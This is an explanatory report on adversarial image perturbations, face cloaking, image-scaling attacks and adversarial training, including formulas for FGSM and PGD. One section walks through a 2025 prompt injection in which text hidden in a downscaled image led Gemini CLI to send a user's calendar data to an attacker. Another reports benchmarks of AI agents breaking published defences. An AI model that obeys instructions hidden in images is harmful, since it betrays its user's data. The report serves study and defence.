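# Visual adversarial perturbations after publication: spread, training on known attacks, and defences that rely on secrecy

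## Visual adversarial perturbations and the order of moves

A visual adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, chosen to make a machine-learning model misread the image or learn the wrong thing from it. Often the change is too small for people to notice. The idea is older than modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work from 2004 on fooling spam filters and reports that in 2013 two groups independently discovered an efficient way to compute such changes for neural networks. People have since used perturbations for opposite purposes, both to get forbidden pictures past filters and to post photographs of themselves without teaching a stranger's face-recognition model what they look like.

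In both cases the technique usually becomes public, first through papers and then through tools that anyone can download. Whether it still works after that depends a good deal on which side had to commit first, and on whether anyone can compute a new perturbation after the other side adapts.

### From pixels to a prediction

An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives about 150,000 numbers. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the classifier as a function from that list to one of a fixed set of labels. A deep neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces a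 score for every label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

Training sets a model's weights using a loss function, which measures how far the output lies from the correct label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the amount the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Carrying the same calculation back one stage further gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, and an attack needs little more than this gradient. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the MIT lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attack as the reverse of training, because the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

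*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a tiny adjustment can be enough, using a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε (epsilon), the total rises most when every value moves by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε·m·n. This rise grows with the number of pixel values, even though the limit on each one stays the same. With 150,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, although each value contributes only 0.00007 on average. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

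Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of perturbed ones.

The recipe derived from the linear argument works, but deep networks are not linear, and how much of their weakness the argument explains is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced what a network computes along the straight path from an image to its perturbed version. The path crossed many separate linear pieces, packed more densely than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption that the network behaves linearly around the image. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

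### The one-step formula and its repeated version

That recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is ∇ₓL, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 for each pixel value. The attacker therefore moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that answer.

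The limit ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 lets each colour value shift by at most eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of such a file after the network rescaled the pixels. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) show a classifier that labels an image of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence, then "airliner" with 99% after the addition of computed noise scaled by 0.005.

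Some published attacks make changes that people can see. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, and got error rates of 99.9% from a shallow classifier and 89.4% from a deeper one. The noise is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. A larger ε makes an error more likely and the change easier to spot, so an error rate quoted without its ε means very little. Even then, ε is only a rough measure of how noticeable a change is to people. A slight rotation changes many pixels by far more than any usual ε, yet it looks harmless and can also fool a classifier.

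One step is a crude way to spend the budget. The gradient describes the loss right at the original image, and a little further on the best direction may be a different one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

The subscript t counts the steps, α is the step size and x₀ is the original image. The "clip" operation keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value, the same limit as before.

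In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether PGD was missing more damaging perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. The experiments support this conjecture well, but isolated worse cases could exist that gradients do not lead to. PGD also supplies the examples for adversarial training, in which the trainer fits a model to perturbed images and recomputes them as the model changes.

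All of this also applies to vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Like classifiers, they have a loss whose gradient can be computed with respect to the pixels.

### Evasion and poisoning

The formulas assume a trained model. Perturbing an image to mislead such a model is called evasion. Poisoning is perturbing images on which a model will later be trained, so that the model learns something false. A cloak is a poisoning perturbation that an image's owner adds before posting the image, to stop a model from learning a face or an artistic style.

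The two are more alike in technique than in purpose. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes face cloaks as adversarial examples computed against existing face-recognition models. A model trained on the cloaked pictures is supposed to associate the person's name with features her real face lacks, and so fail to recognise her in an ordinary photograph that somebody else takes later. The training pictures are still correctly labelled, since each carries her name and any human viewer would see her face in it.

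### What the attacker can see, and transfer

An attacker must know a model's weights to compute its gradients. White-box access means seeing a system's internals, black-box access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs, and there are many levels between the two. Some black-box services return a confidence score for every label and others return only the winning label, but in either case an attacker can estimate from the answers which changes help. According to NIST, a black-box attack using recent methods typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed.

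An attacker who cannot query the target can still compute a perturbation on a surrogate, an available model that does a similar job and to which the attacker has full white-box access. The perturbation may also work on the target, which is called transfer. Transfer occurs because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between labels. NIST cites research that attributes the strength of transfer to the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Some attackers compute one perturbation against several surrogates at once.

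Perturbations are usually weaker against a model other than the one they were computed on. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations on a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training and tested them on one that had not. The second classifier misclassified 40.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 89.4% in a direct attack on a model without adversarial training. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, found that attackers who knew about the training data or the training process could make transferred perturbations almost as effective as those computed with knowledge of the model.

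Owners of cloaked images depend on transfer from the start because they do not know which model will train on their pictures, and that model may not exist yet.

### Who moves first

In an evasion attack, the developer moves first by choosing a defence, training the model and deploying it. The attacker then studies the deployed model and computes a perturbation against it. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. If the developer later retrains the model, the attacker can repeat the calculation with the new model's gradient. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore argue that evasion favours the attacker.

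Attackers have the advantage only if they can still send a new image. When a platform uses a different model to rescan a perturbed picture uploaded last year, the attacker cannot revise that picture to fool the new model.

With a cloak, the picture's owner normally moves first. The owner perturbs the picture and posts it, and a scraper downloads a copy. Nobody can change the perturbation in that copy, and the model trainer moves next. The trainer can collect examples of the cloak and train on them, purify the image (process it to remove the perturbation while keeping the content), or curate the data (select, filter or add training examples before training begins). The trainer can also wait a year and use a newer model that the cloak wasn't designed for. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues formalise this as a game in rounds, in which an improved cloak protects only the pictures that owners have yet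 to post. They add that the owner normally has no access to the trainer's model, and so never finds out whether the cloak worked.

The research papers use confusing terms. Poisoning researchers call whoever perturbs the training data the "attacker" and whoever trains the model the "defender". Applied to face cloaks, this makes the person protecting her privacy the attacker and the company harvesting her photographs the defender, an oddity that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note. This report uses the plainer terms "image owner" and "model trainer" from here on.

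### What becomes public

Calling a perturbation technique "public" can mean that the idea is known, that working code is available, or that perturbed images are in circulation.

The formula for the one-step attack fits on a line, and a programmer who has read it can write a version without help. The CleverHans library, described in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), removed even that effort by offering the attack as a ready-made function with ε as a setting. Makers of cloaks have a stronger reason to release something usable, because their tools are meant for people with no technical background. Among the face cloaks that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues discuss, Fawkes was released as open-source software and LowKey as a web service.

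Keeping a web service's source code private does little to stop a model trainer, who can submit thousands of clean pictures, receive the cloaked versions and train on the matched pairs. Published cloaked images reveal less, because they normally arrive without their originals. They are also the only kind of release that their maker cannot revise, since new code can replace old code on a download page but the copies in a scraper's archive stay as they were.

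### What stays secret, and Kerckhoffs's principle

A defence that relies on secrecy may hide its algorithm, its weights, a key, or access to a detector. The weights are the numbers that training produced. Hiding them denies an attacker the exact gradient, but the attacker can still query the model or use a surrogate. A key is a secret value that selects one of the very many behaviours a known algorithm could show. A detector is a program that decides whether an image carries a perturbation or a hidden mark, or matches a known picture. Its operator may hide the program and also withhold its results from outsiders. Withholding the results matters because anyone who can submit images and see the results has black-box access and can keep altering an image until the result changes.

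Military cryptographers debated what to keep secret long before machine-learning models existed. In his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. One was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system, its tables, code books and machines, as distinct from the key. He objected to relying on the secrecy of these materials for a practical reason, which was that too many people have to hold them, and any engagement in which one of those people takes part can expose the whole system.

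The modern form of Kerckhoffs' principle is that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should be treated as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Petitcolas draws from it a wider rule that security systems should have few secrets and that those secrets should be easy to replace.

Unlike an algorithm, a key meets that description. A computer can generate a new random key at once, and in a sound system knowing the old key does not help an attacker guess the new one. An algorithm takes months to design, and every installed copy contains it, so one leak or one successful attempt at reverse engineering exposes it for all users. No one is safe again until a replacement has been invented, tested and distributed. Weights fall between the two. A developer can train a new set, at a cost, but a perturbation that worked on the old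 weights may well transfer to the new ones.

Researchers on adversarial perturbations adopted the principle mainly as a standard for testing. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues complain of a "cottage industry" of defences that other researchers broke, often very quickly, and ask evaluators to assume an adaptive attacker. A defence may work in practice for a while because nobody has examined it closely, but its developer cannot tell for how long.

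Replaceable keys have a limit too. Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage on which no army should count through a long campaign. He pointed out that once the enemy has worked out one message, it can read every other message in the same key. Likewise, a new key protects only images released after the change. For face cloaks, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that secret randomness for each user might stop a trainer from learning one person's cloak by studying another's. No existing tool had this feature in 2021, and they called its design an open problem. It would not stop a trainer who waits for a better model.

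## How published attacks reach tools, products and users

In August 2019, researchers published a way to hide one picture inside another so that the hidden picture appears only when a computer shrinks the image. A second group explained why the attack works and published a defence in 2020, but five years later the attack still worked on several of Google's AI products. This image-scaling attack is a useful example of how attacks move from papers to products because it is simple enough to understand completely and because its defence, unlike most in this field, held up when its inventors tried hard to break it.

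### How shrinking can change a picture

Many image models accept images of only one size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined nine popular models in *Seeing is Not Believing* and found that all of them had a fixed input size, most often 224 by 224 pixels. Photographs are usually larger, so a program shrinks them before they reach the model. This is part of preprocessing, which is everything a system does to an image between the upload and the model.

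Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies single pixels from a regular grid and discards the rest. If a program reduces an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, it keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block, so only 50,176 of the original 802,816 pixels reach the model. An attacker who wants the model to receive a different picture needs to replace only those pixels. A person looking at the full-size image sees mostly the other 15 pixels in each block, and may mistake the altered ones for slight graininess.

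If a block has 15 white pixels (value 255) and one black pixel (value 0) on the sampling grid, its average value is 239, so it looks very light grey from a normal distance. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps only the black pixel.

Other methods blend several neighbouring pixels into each new one, which makes hiding a picture harder but often still possible. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived an upper limit on the share r of original pixels that influence the result:

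r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

β is the scaling ratio, the original size divided by the new size, and σ is the width in pixels of the window that the method blends. The subscripts mark the horizontal and vertical directions. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a window one pixel wide, so at a ratio of 4 the limit is 1/16, as in the example. Bilinear scaling usually has a window two pixels wide, which raises the limit to 4/16, and in the researchers' example the hidden picture then began to show at full size. With a bicubic window four pixels wide, the limit reaches 16/16, so the attacker has to alter every pixel and the attack fails.

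But the attacker chooses the size of the uploaded image. With a bilinear window of fixed width 2, an image eight times too large in each direction brings the limit back down to 4/64, or 1/16.

### The 2019 attack

Xiao and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. In Quiring and colleagues' notation it is:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

S is the picture people should see, T is the smaller picture the model should receive, and Δ is the change to S. Unlike in PGD, ε limits how far the shrunken picture may differ from T, and the solver makes Δ as small as it can. The problem includes no loss function or model weights. Common scaling methods compute each new pixel as a fixed weighted sum of old ones, so standard mathematical software can solve the problem directly.

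The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, which are easy to find out for open software. Xiao and colleagues succeeded against the default scaling methods in three frameworks for building models: Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. In one test, shrinking a picture of a sheep turned it into a picture of a wolf, and the model labelled it a wolf.

Commercial services hide which software library, method and size they use. The researchers recovered these details from four services, run by Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, by sending test images. Each image concealed small pictures of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal would appear only under one combination of library, method and size, so the returned label revealed the combination in use. With two libraries, three methods and 100 possible sizes, there were 600 combinations. Each image tested four of them, so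 the search took at most 150 queries and a few minutes.

The researchers then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. For every image, the top label from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent was "sheep" or "goat". Azure returned more complicated descriptions, but it tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The researchers reported the flaw to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began work on fixes, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

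### The 2020 cure

Xiao and colleagues suggested some countermeasures, including comparing an image's colours before and after shrinking. In their sheep-and-wolf example, the colour similarity was 0.96 for the ordinary image and 0.50 for the attack image. *Decamouflage* (2020), a framework for detecting scaling attacks, took the same general approach. Quiring and colleagues objected that a system that detects attacks must still deal with the images it rejects, and they looked for a way to remove the flaw itself.

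Researchers read the source code of three widely used imaging libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's image module. OpenCV and TensorFlow used a fixed-width blending window for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, however much the image had to shrink. For every method except nearest-neighbour, Pillow widened the window in proportion to the scaling ratio, so an attacker gains nothing by uploading a larger image.

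All three libraries also offered area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. In the block with 15 white pixels and one black one, area scaling returns 239 instead of 0. An attacker who wants a black pixel has to blacken the whole block, which makes the change visible.

Quiring and colleagues asked 36 volunteers what they could see in attack images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the volunteers missed the hidden picture in most images once the scaling ratio passed 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted it.

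The researchers then designed two adaptive attacks on area scaling. One spread small changes over all the pixels in a block, and the other changed a few pixels to pure black or white until the block's average reached the required value. Both attacks produced the wrong label every time but failed because the hidden picture was visible at full size. The second typically had to overwrite about half of the image. Choosing a source picture that already resembled the target did not make either attack succeed.

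Quiring and colleagues built a filter for systems that must keep a vulnerable scaling method. Before the image is shrunk, the filter takes each pixel that the method would use and replaces it with the median of the surrounding pixels, leaving out any that the method would also use. The filter restored the model's original prediction on attack images at least 99.6% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Attacks adapted to the filter left obvious traces.

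Area scaling can blur details that a model needs, and remnants of an attack may still make the model choose a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Both area scaling and the filter are slower than nearest-neighbour scaling. The delay is small compared with the time a large network takes to process an image, but it could matter in a real-time system. The researchers released their code, including a version that plugs into TensorFlow.

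### Why training does not repair this flaw

Training on examples of the attack, which developers can try against ordinary pixel perturbations, would backfire against image-scaling attacks. A scaling-attack image might look like a sheep at full size but become a clean picture of a wolf when shrunk, and the model receives only the shrunken picture. Training on such images with the correct label, "sheep", would teach the model to call wolves sheep. Quiring and colleagues also point out that the attack would succeed even against a model fully robust to adversarial perturbations, because the model's answer is right for the picture it gets.

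Fixing the preprocessing, on the other hand, protects every model that uses it, including models not yet trained. It also limits what an attacker gains by adapting, because an image recomputed to get past area scaling is noticeably manipulated. Quiring and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, as well as the scaling method and final size, so the fix meets Kerckhoffs's standard without needing a key. The four cloud services had relied, perhaps unintentionally, on outsiders not knowing two settings, which 150 queries were enough to find.

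One defence suggested by Xiao and colleagues works rather like a key. The system deletes randomly chosen rows or columns before it shrinks the image, so the attacker cannot predict which pixels will be used to make the smaller one. Careless deletion, however, degrades the picture.

### The attack on AI assistants in 2025

A wrong animal label does little harm, but vision-language models can also read, so a hidden picture can contain written instructions. Some assistants built on these models can send email or open a calendar. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model processes, in the hope that it will follow them as if they came from its user.

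Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack that hides text in an image so that it appears only when software shrinks the image. The security company's main demonstration targeted Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that people operate by typing commands. The user had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that let it act in other applications. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking image, the software shrank it and the hidden text appeared. The user never saw the text because the program offers no preview. The assistant followed the text and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

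The assistant did not ask for permission because the Zapier connection's default configuration approved all such actions in advance. Google said that the danger arises only when a user has switched off safeguards, and that the product's own default configuration is not vulnerable. Both accounts can be true, because the permissive setting came with an add-on, and a user who accepted its defaults may not have realised that she had switched anything off.

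Trail of Bits also got hidden text through to the model in Gemini's web version and API, in Google Assistant on an Android phone, in Vertex AI Studio and in Genspark, an assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio made the problem worse by showing the user the full-size image while the model worked from a smaller version.

The attackers again had to find out how each product shrank its images. They sent checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and could usually identify both the method and the software library from the distortions that came back. They needed a more refined version of Xiao and colleagues' search because libraries implement methods of the same name differently.

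Trail of Bits released a free tool, Anamorpher, which produces attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. It has a graphical interface, and users can add their own scaling methods. Anyone who wanted to try the attack in 2019 had to understand a paper and set up a solver. With Anamorpher, most of the remaining work is identifying the target's scaling method. A talk of the same name at the security conference Black Hat Europe (2025) extended the idea to other preprocessing steps, including audio transformations.

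### Why a published cure had not arrived

The most likely explanation is that the flaw moved to a part of the system where few people were looking for it. The software around a model often still shrinks large uploads. But Trail of Bits points out that newer models are less likely to require a fixed image size, so an engineer who knew about the old attack could reasonably have thought it obsolete. The company calls the vulnerability underexposed but widespread.

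Developers could not easily tell whether a product was safe. In 2020 Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default, but their versions differed in ways the shared name did not show. PyTorch took its version from Pillow, which used a wide window that made the attack visible. Caffe and TensorFlow used narrow windows that did not. Every product also makes its own call to a scaling function, so researchers can't repair them all at once, and a report sent to four cloud companies in 2019 could not cover products that did not yet exist.

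Trail of Bits gives different advice from Quiring and colleagues. The company argues against searching for the least vulnerable scaling method, because the attack is not limited to the three methods it used. It prefers limiting the size of uploads, not shrinking images, and always showing users exactly what the model receives. Quiring and colleagues' results support a simpler choice, area scaling, which Anamorpher does not target.

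Those results may not carry over fully to hidden text. The attacker in the 2020 experiments had to produce a whole photograph that changed a model's label, whereas an instruction only has to be legible. Whatever scaling method is used, a model might read faint lettering on a dark background that a person overlooks. Trail of Bits' strongest recommendation is that text inside an image should never start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. This safeguard does not depend on scaling, so it would have stopped the calendar theft even if the hidden text had reached the model.

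### Attack libraries and old methods on new models

Anamorpher serves one attack. General libraries have done the same job for pixel perturbations for much longer. Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, like CleverHans, collect published attacks behind a common interface. A newcomer who uses one has less reason to wonder whether a failed attack was a programming mistake. (Sometimes outsiders build what they need without the owner's help, as they did when they reconstructed NeuralHash, Apple's program for matching images.)

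Libraries have made it easier to attack an undefended model, but also easier to test a defended one badly. Many defences break the gradient calculation, for instance by processing the image in a way that has no useful gradient. A stock attack then fails, and the defence looks strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden or misleading gradients are the most common reason papers wrongly claim that a defence is robust.

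Attack methods developed for earlier image classifiers are now used on newer kinds of model. In January 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA published *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, which shows developers how to apply PGD to PaliGemma 2, an openly available vision-language model. The example uses a picture of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?", which the model normally answers with "stop".

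A classifier scores labels, while a vision-language model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in its answer. NVIDIA used the score for "stop" minus the score for "go" as the loss and adjusted the pixels to reduce it. After four steps, "stop" still scored higher, at 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" scored higher after eight steps, and after 20 the scores were 13.7 for "go" and 5.6 for "stop". The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so by the end the model was roughly 3,400 times as likely to answer "go" as "stop".

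The only substantial change from the classifier version is which scores are compared, but the range of possible errors is much wider. A traffic-light classifier might have two labels, whereas PaliGemma 2 can produce any token in its vocabulary, and NVIDIA used the same procedure to make it answer "eject". A developer who had prepared the rest of the system for a wrong "go" might not have planned for "eject".

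The demonstration relied on narrow conditions, since the attacker had the complete model and knew the exact question in advance. NVIDIA also computed a patch, a small square of altered pixels meant to imitate a sticker, but found that it would probably fail on a real street, where it would have to be aligned to the exact pixel. Attackers can make patches sturdier by computing them over many shifted, rotated and relit versions of the scene. Patches may be more practical on a screen, where an advertisement occupies a known rectangle and an AI agent operating the computer will see it.

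### Demonstrations and incidents

In all the attacks described so far, researchers were testing whether they could attack a system. Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 work on image scaling reports a victim. Xiao and colleagues outlined several crimes that the attack would allow, such as poisoning public training sets, getting banned pictures past content filters and writing a contract that reads differently on two screens. They wrote that they had no evidence that anyone was poisoning training sets this way.

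The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a victim who opens the original file sees nothing wrong with it. Attacks are probably rare anyway, because criminals often have easier options. Xiao and colleagues concede, for example, that a website can use an ordinary script to show different content to different visitors.

People do alter images to get past filters, and the 2019 study *Stealthy Porn* examined such images in illicit online promotion. But these alterations are not necessarily computed perturbations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue against assuming that they are. Outside research, the clearest use of computed perturbations is by people who have downloaded cloaking tools to protect their own photographs or artwork.

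### Whether AI agents can do the work

If a lack of skill keeps many attackers from using the published literature, an AI system that could read a paper and write the attack would remove that obstacle. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how close language models had come to doing this. Human researchers do this task for publication, and by the benchmark's count they have shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences against image perturbations to be ineffective.

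The researchers began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large public archive over ten years, and narrowed them to 211 that described distinct defences and linked to code. Even as specialists, they could not get most of the code to work after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 46 papers and 51 working implementations.

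They also added 24 textbook defences from a Google self-study course. These come from the research literature too, but the course's creators rewrote them to be as short and clear as possible.

An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within a set limit, which is 8/255 for colour photographs. A defence counts as broken when its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its accuracy on the originals. The agent may use any method, and scoring needs no human judgement.

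In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defended model to run, makes it possible to compute gradients through the model, tries the one-step attack to check that the gradients are useful, and then runs PGD. The first results appeared in March 2025, and newer models had raised the scores by the time the final version came out in July.

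| Agent | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March) | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 (July) | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents (July) | 87% | 37% |

The textbook set uses ideas from the same literature, so most of the gap probably comes from the code rather than the mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures fit this explanation, since more than half came before it had usable gradients. It got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. The one-step attack worked on 13 of these, and PGD, which repeats the step, worked on 11 of the 13.

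Old software causes a good part of the difficulty. Sixteen of the real defences used the first version of TensorFlow, and no model broke any of them, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 21% to 31%, still well below its 54% on the textbook set. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different defences, and some of the real ones may be harder to break.

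Some models may have seen published attacks on these defences during training, which would inflate their scores. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because giving an agent the paper that explained how to break a defence did not significantly improve its results. The finding also suggests that publishing an attack did little to help agents of that time carry it out, since they still could not get the old code to work when they had the explanation.

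Untidy code therefore gave some defences unplanned protection, which is unlikely to last. An attempt in the March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an attacker can afford to try again with every new model. The best score on real defences rose from 21% to 37% in about four months. These figures come from the models of mid-2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Work on text has since gone further. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in its comparison, given full access to the models' internals.

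## Pixel noise against image classifiers, and what training on it achieves

When an attack becomes public, a developer's natural response is to train the model on perturbed images with their correct labels. The developer can compute a set of these images once and add it to the training data, which prepares the model for perturbations that already exist. Another option is adversarial training, in which the developer keeps computing new perturbations against the model as it changes, in the hope that it will resist perturbations nobody has computed yet.

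### A linear example

Consider a linear model that tells cats from dogs by adding up 1,000 weighted pixel values. A total above zero means "cat". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a cat scores 0.2. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, against the sign of its weight lowers the score by:

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31

Here |wᵢ| is the size of the i-th weight. The score falls from 0.2 to −0.11, and the model answers "dog".

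The developer stores this pattern and retrains the model on pictures that carry it. Training can succeed by making the weights orthogonal to the pattern, so that the pattern's effects on the score cancel out. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 weights change sign and all keep their size. The old pattern now lowers the score by 0.16 through half of the pixel values and raises it by 0.16 through the other half. When the developer tests the model on the stored set, the attack no longer works.

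But an attacker who can see the new weights only has to recompute the pattern to match their signs. The weight sizes still add up to 10, so the new pattern shifts the score by 0.31, as before.

To make the model resist every pattern, training has to reduce the sum of the weight sizes. If it set 600 of the weights to zero, the worst possible pattern would shift the score by only 0.13, so a picture that still scored 0.2 would be classified as a cat even with that pattern added. The 600 ignored pixels probably carried some useful information, though, so the model would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Deep networks trained to be robust usually lose accuracy on ordinary pictures too.

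Training on the stored pattern is still useful against a perturbation that nobody can recompute. (Old perturbations can also lose their effect on newer models without any such training, as happened with face cloaks.)

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation is δ, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as those that change no pixel value by more than ε. E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner part is the attack, a search over S for the perturbation that raises the loss L the most. The outer part is training, a search for the weights θ that minimise this worst-case loss.

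If the worst loss were close to zero for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker used. A developer who trains against a list of known attacks gets no such guarantee. According to the 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang and colleagues had already posed the min-max problem in 2015 and pointed out that solving it depends on finding strong perturbations.

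Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of training images, their program starts at a random point within the ε limit, runs PGD against the current weights and then takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed images. They used seven PGD steps for colour photographs, so each update needed about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

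The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the trainer can ignore this change, because the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, and PGD finds only approximate solutions, but in the experiments the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily. Because PGD may miss a worse perturbation, a low training loss is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

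Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, but the network classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with an ε of 8/255. Perturbations transferred from other networks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% when they came from a separately trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy that had undergone ordinary training.

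The method worked much better on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, at an ε of 0.3. It was less reliable with small networks, which sometimes gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

### Why one-step training failed

Early adversarial training used the one-step attack because it takes little computation. Mądry and colleagues found that at a large ε the network overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. At a smaller ε, the loss around an image is often close enough to linear for one step to find much the same perturbation as PGD.

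The 2021 survey attributes the failure to one-step training's reliance on a linear approximation of the loss. Training on this approximation leaves the loss sharply curved near the training images, so the gradient at the original image points towards a fairly harmless change. PGD can still find a damaging change nearby in another direction.

A developer who tests such a network only with the one-step attack will not notice the problem. Shaham and colleagues tested this way and reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. No classifier can tell what the original image was, so the 70% accuracy was due to the weakness of the test.

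One published defence came close to training on a stored set. Na and colleagues trained a first model, computed perturbations on it with a repeated attack and added them to the training data of a second model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported that the second model's accuracy was 16% with an ε of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training at the same ε. This agrees with the linear example, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stored perturbations because Na and colleagues also trained the second model on one-step attacks and changed its loss function.

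### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences look strong only because they break the gradient calculation, an effect called gradient masking. The damaging perturbations still exist, but ordinary PGD cannot find them.

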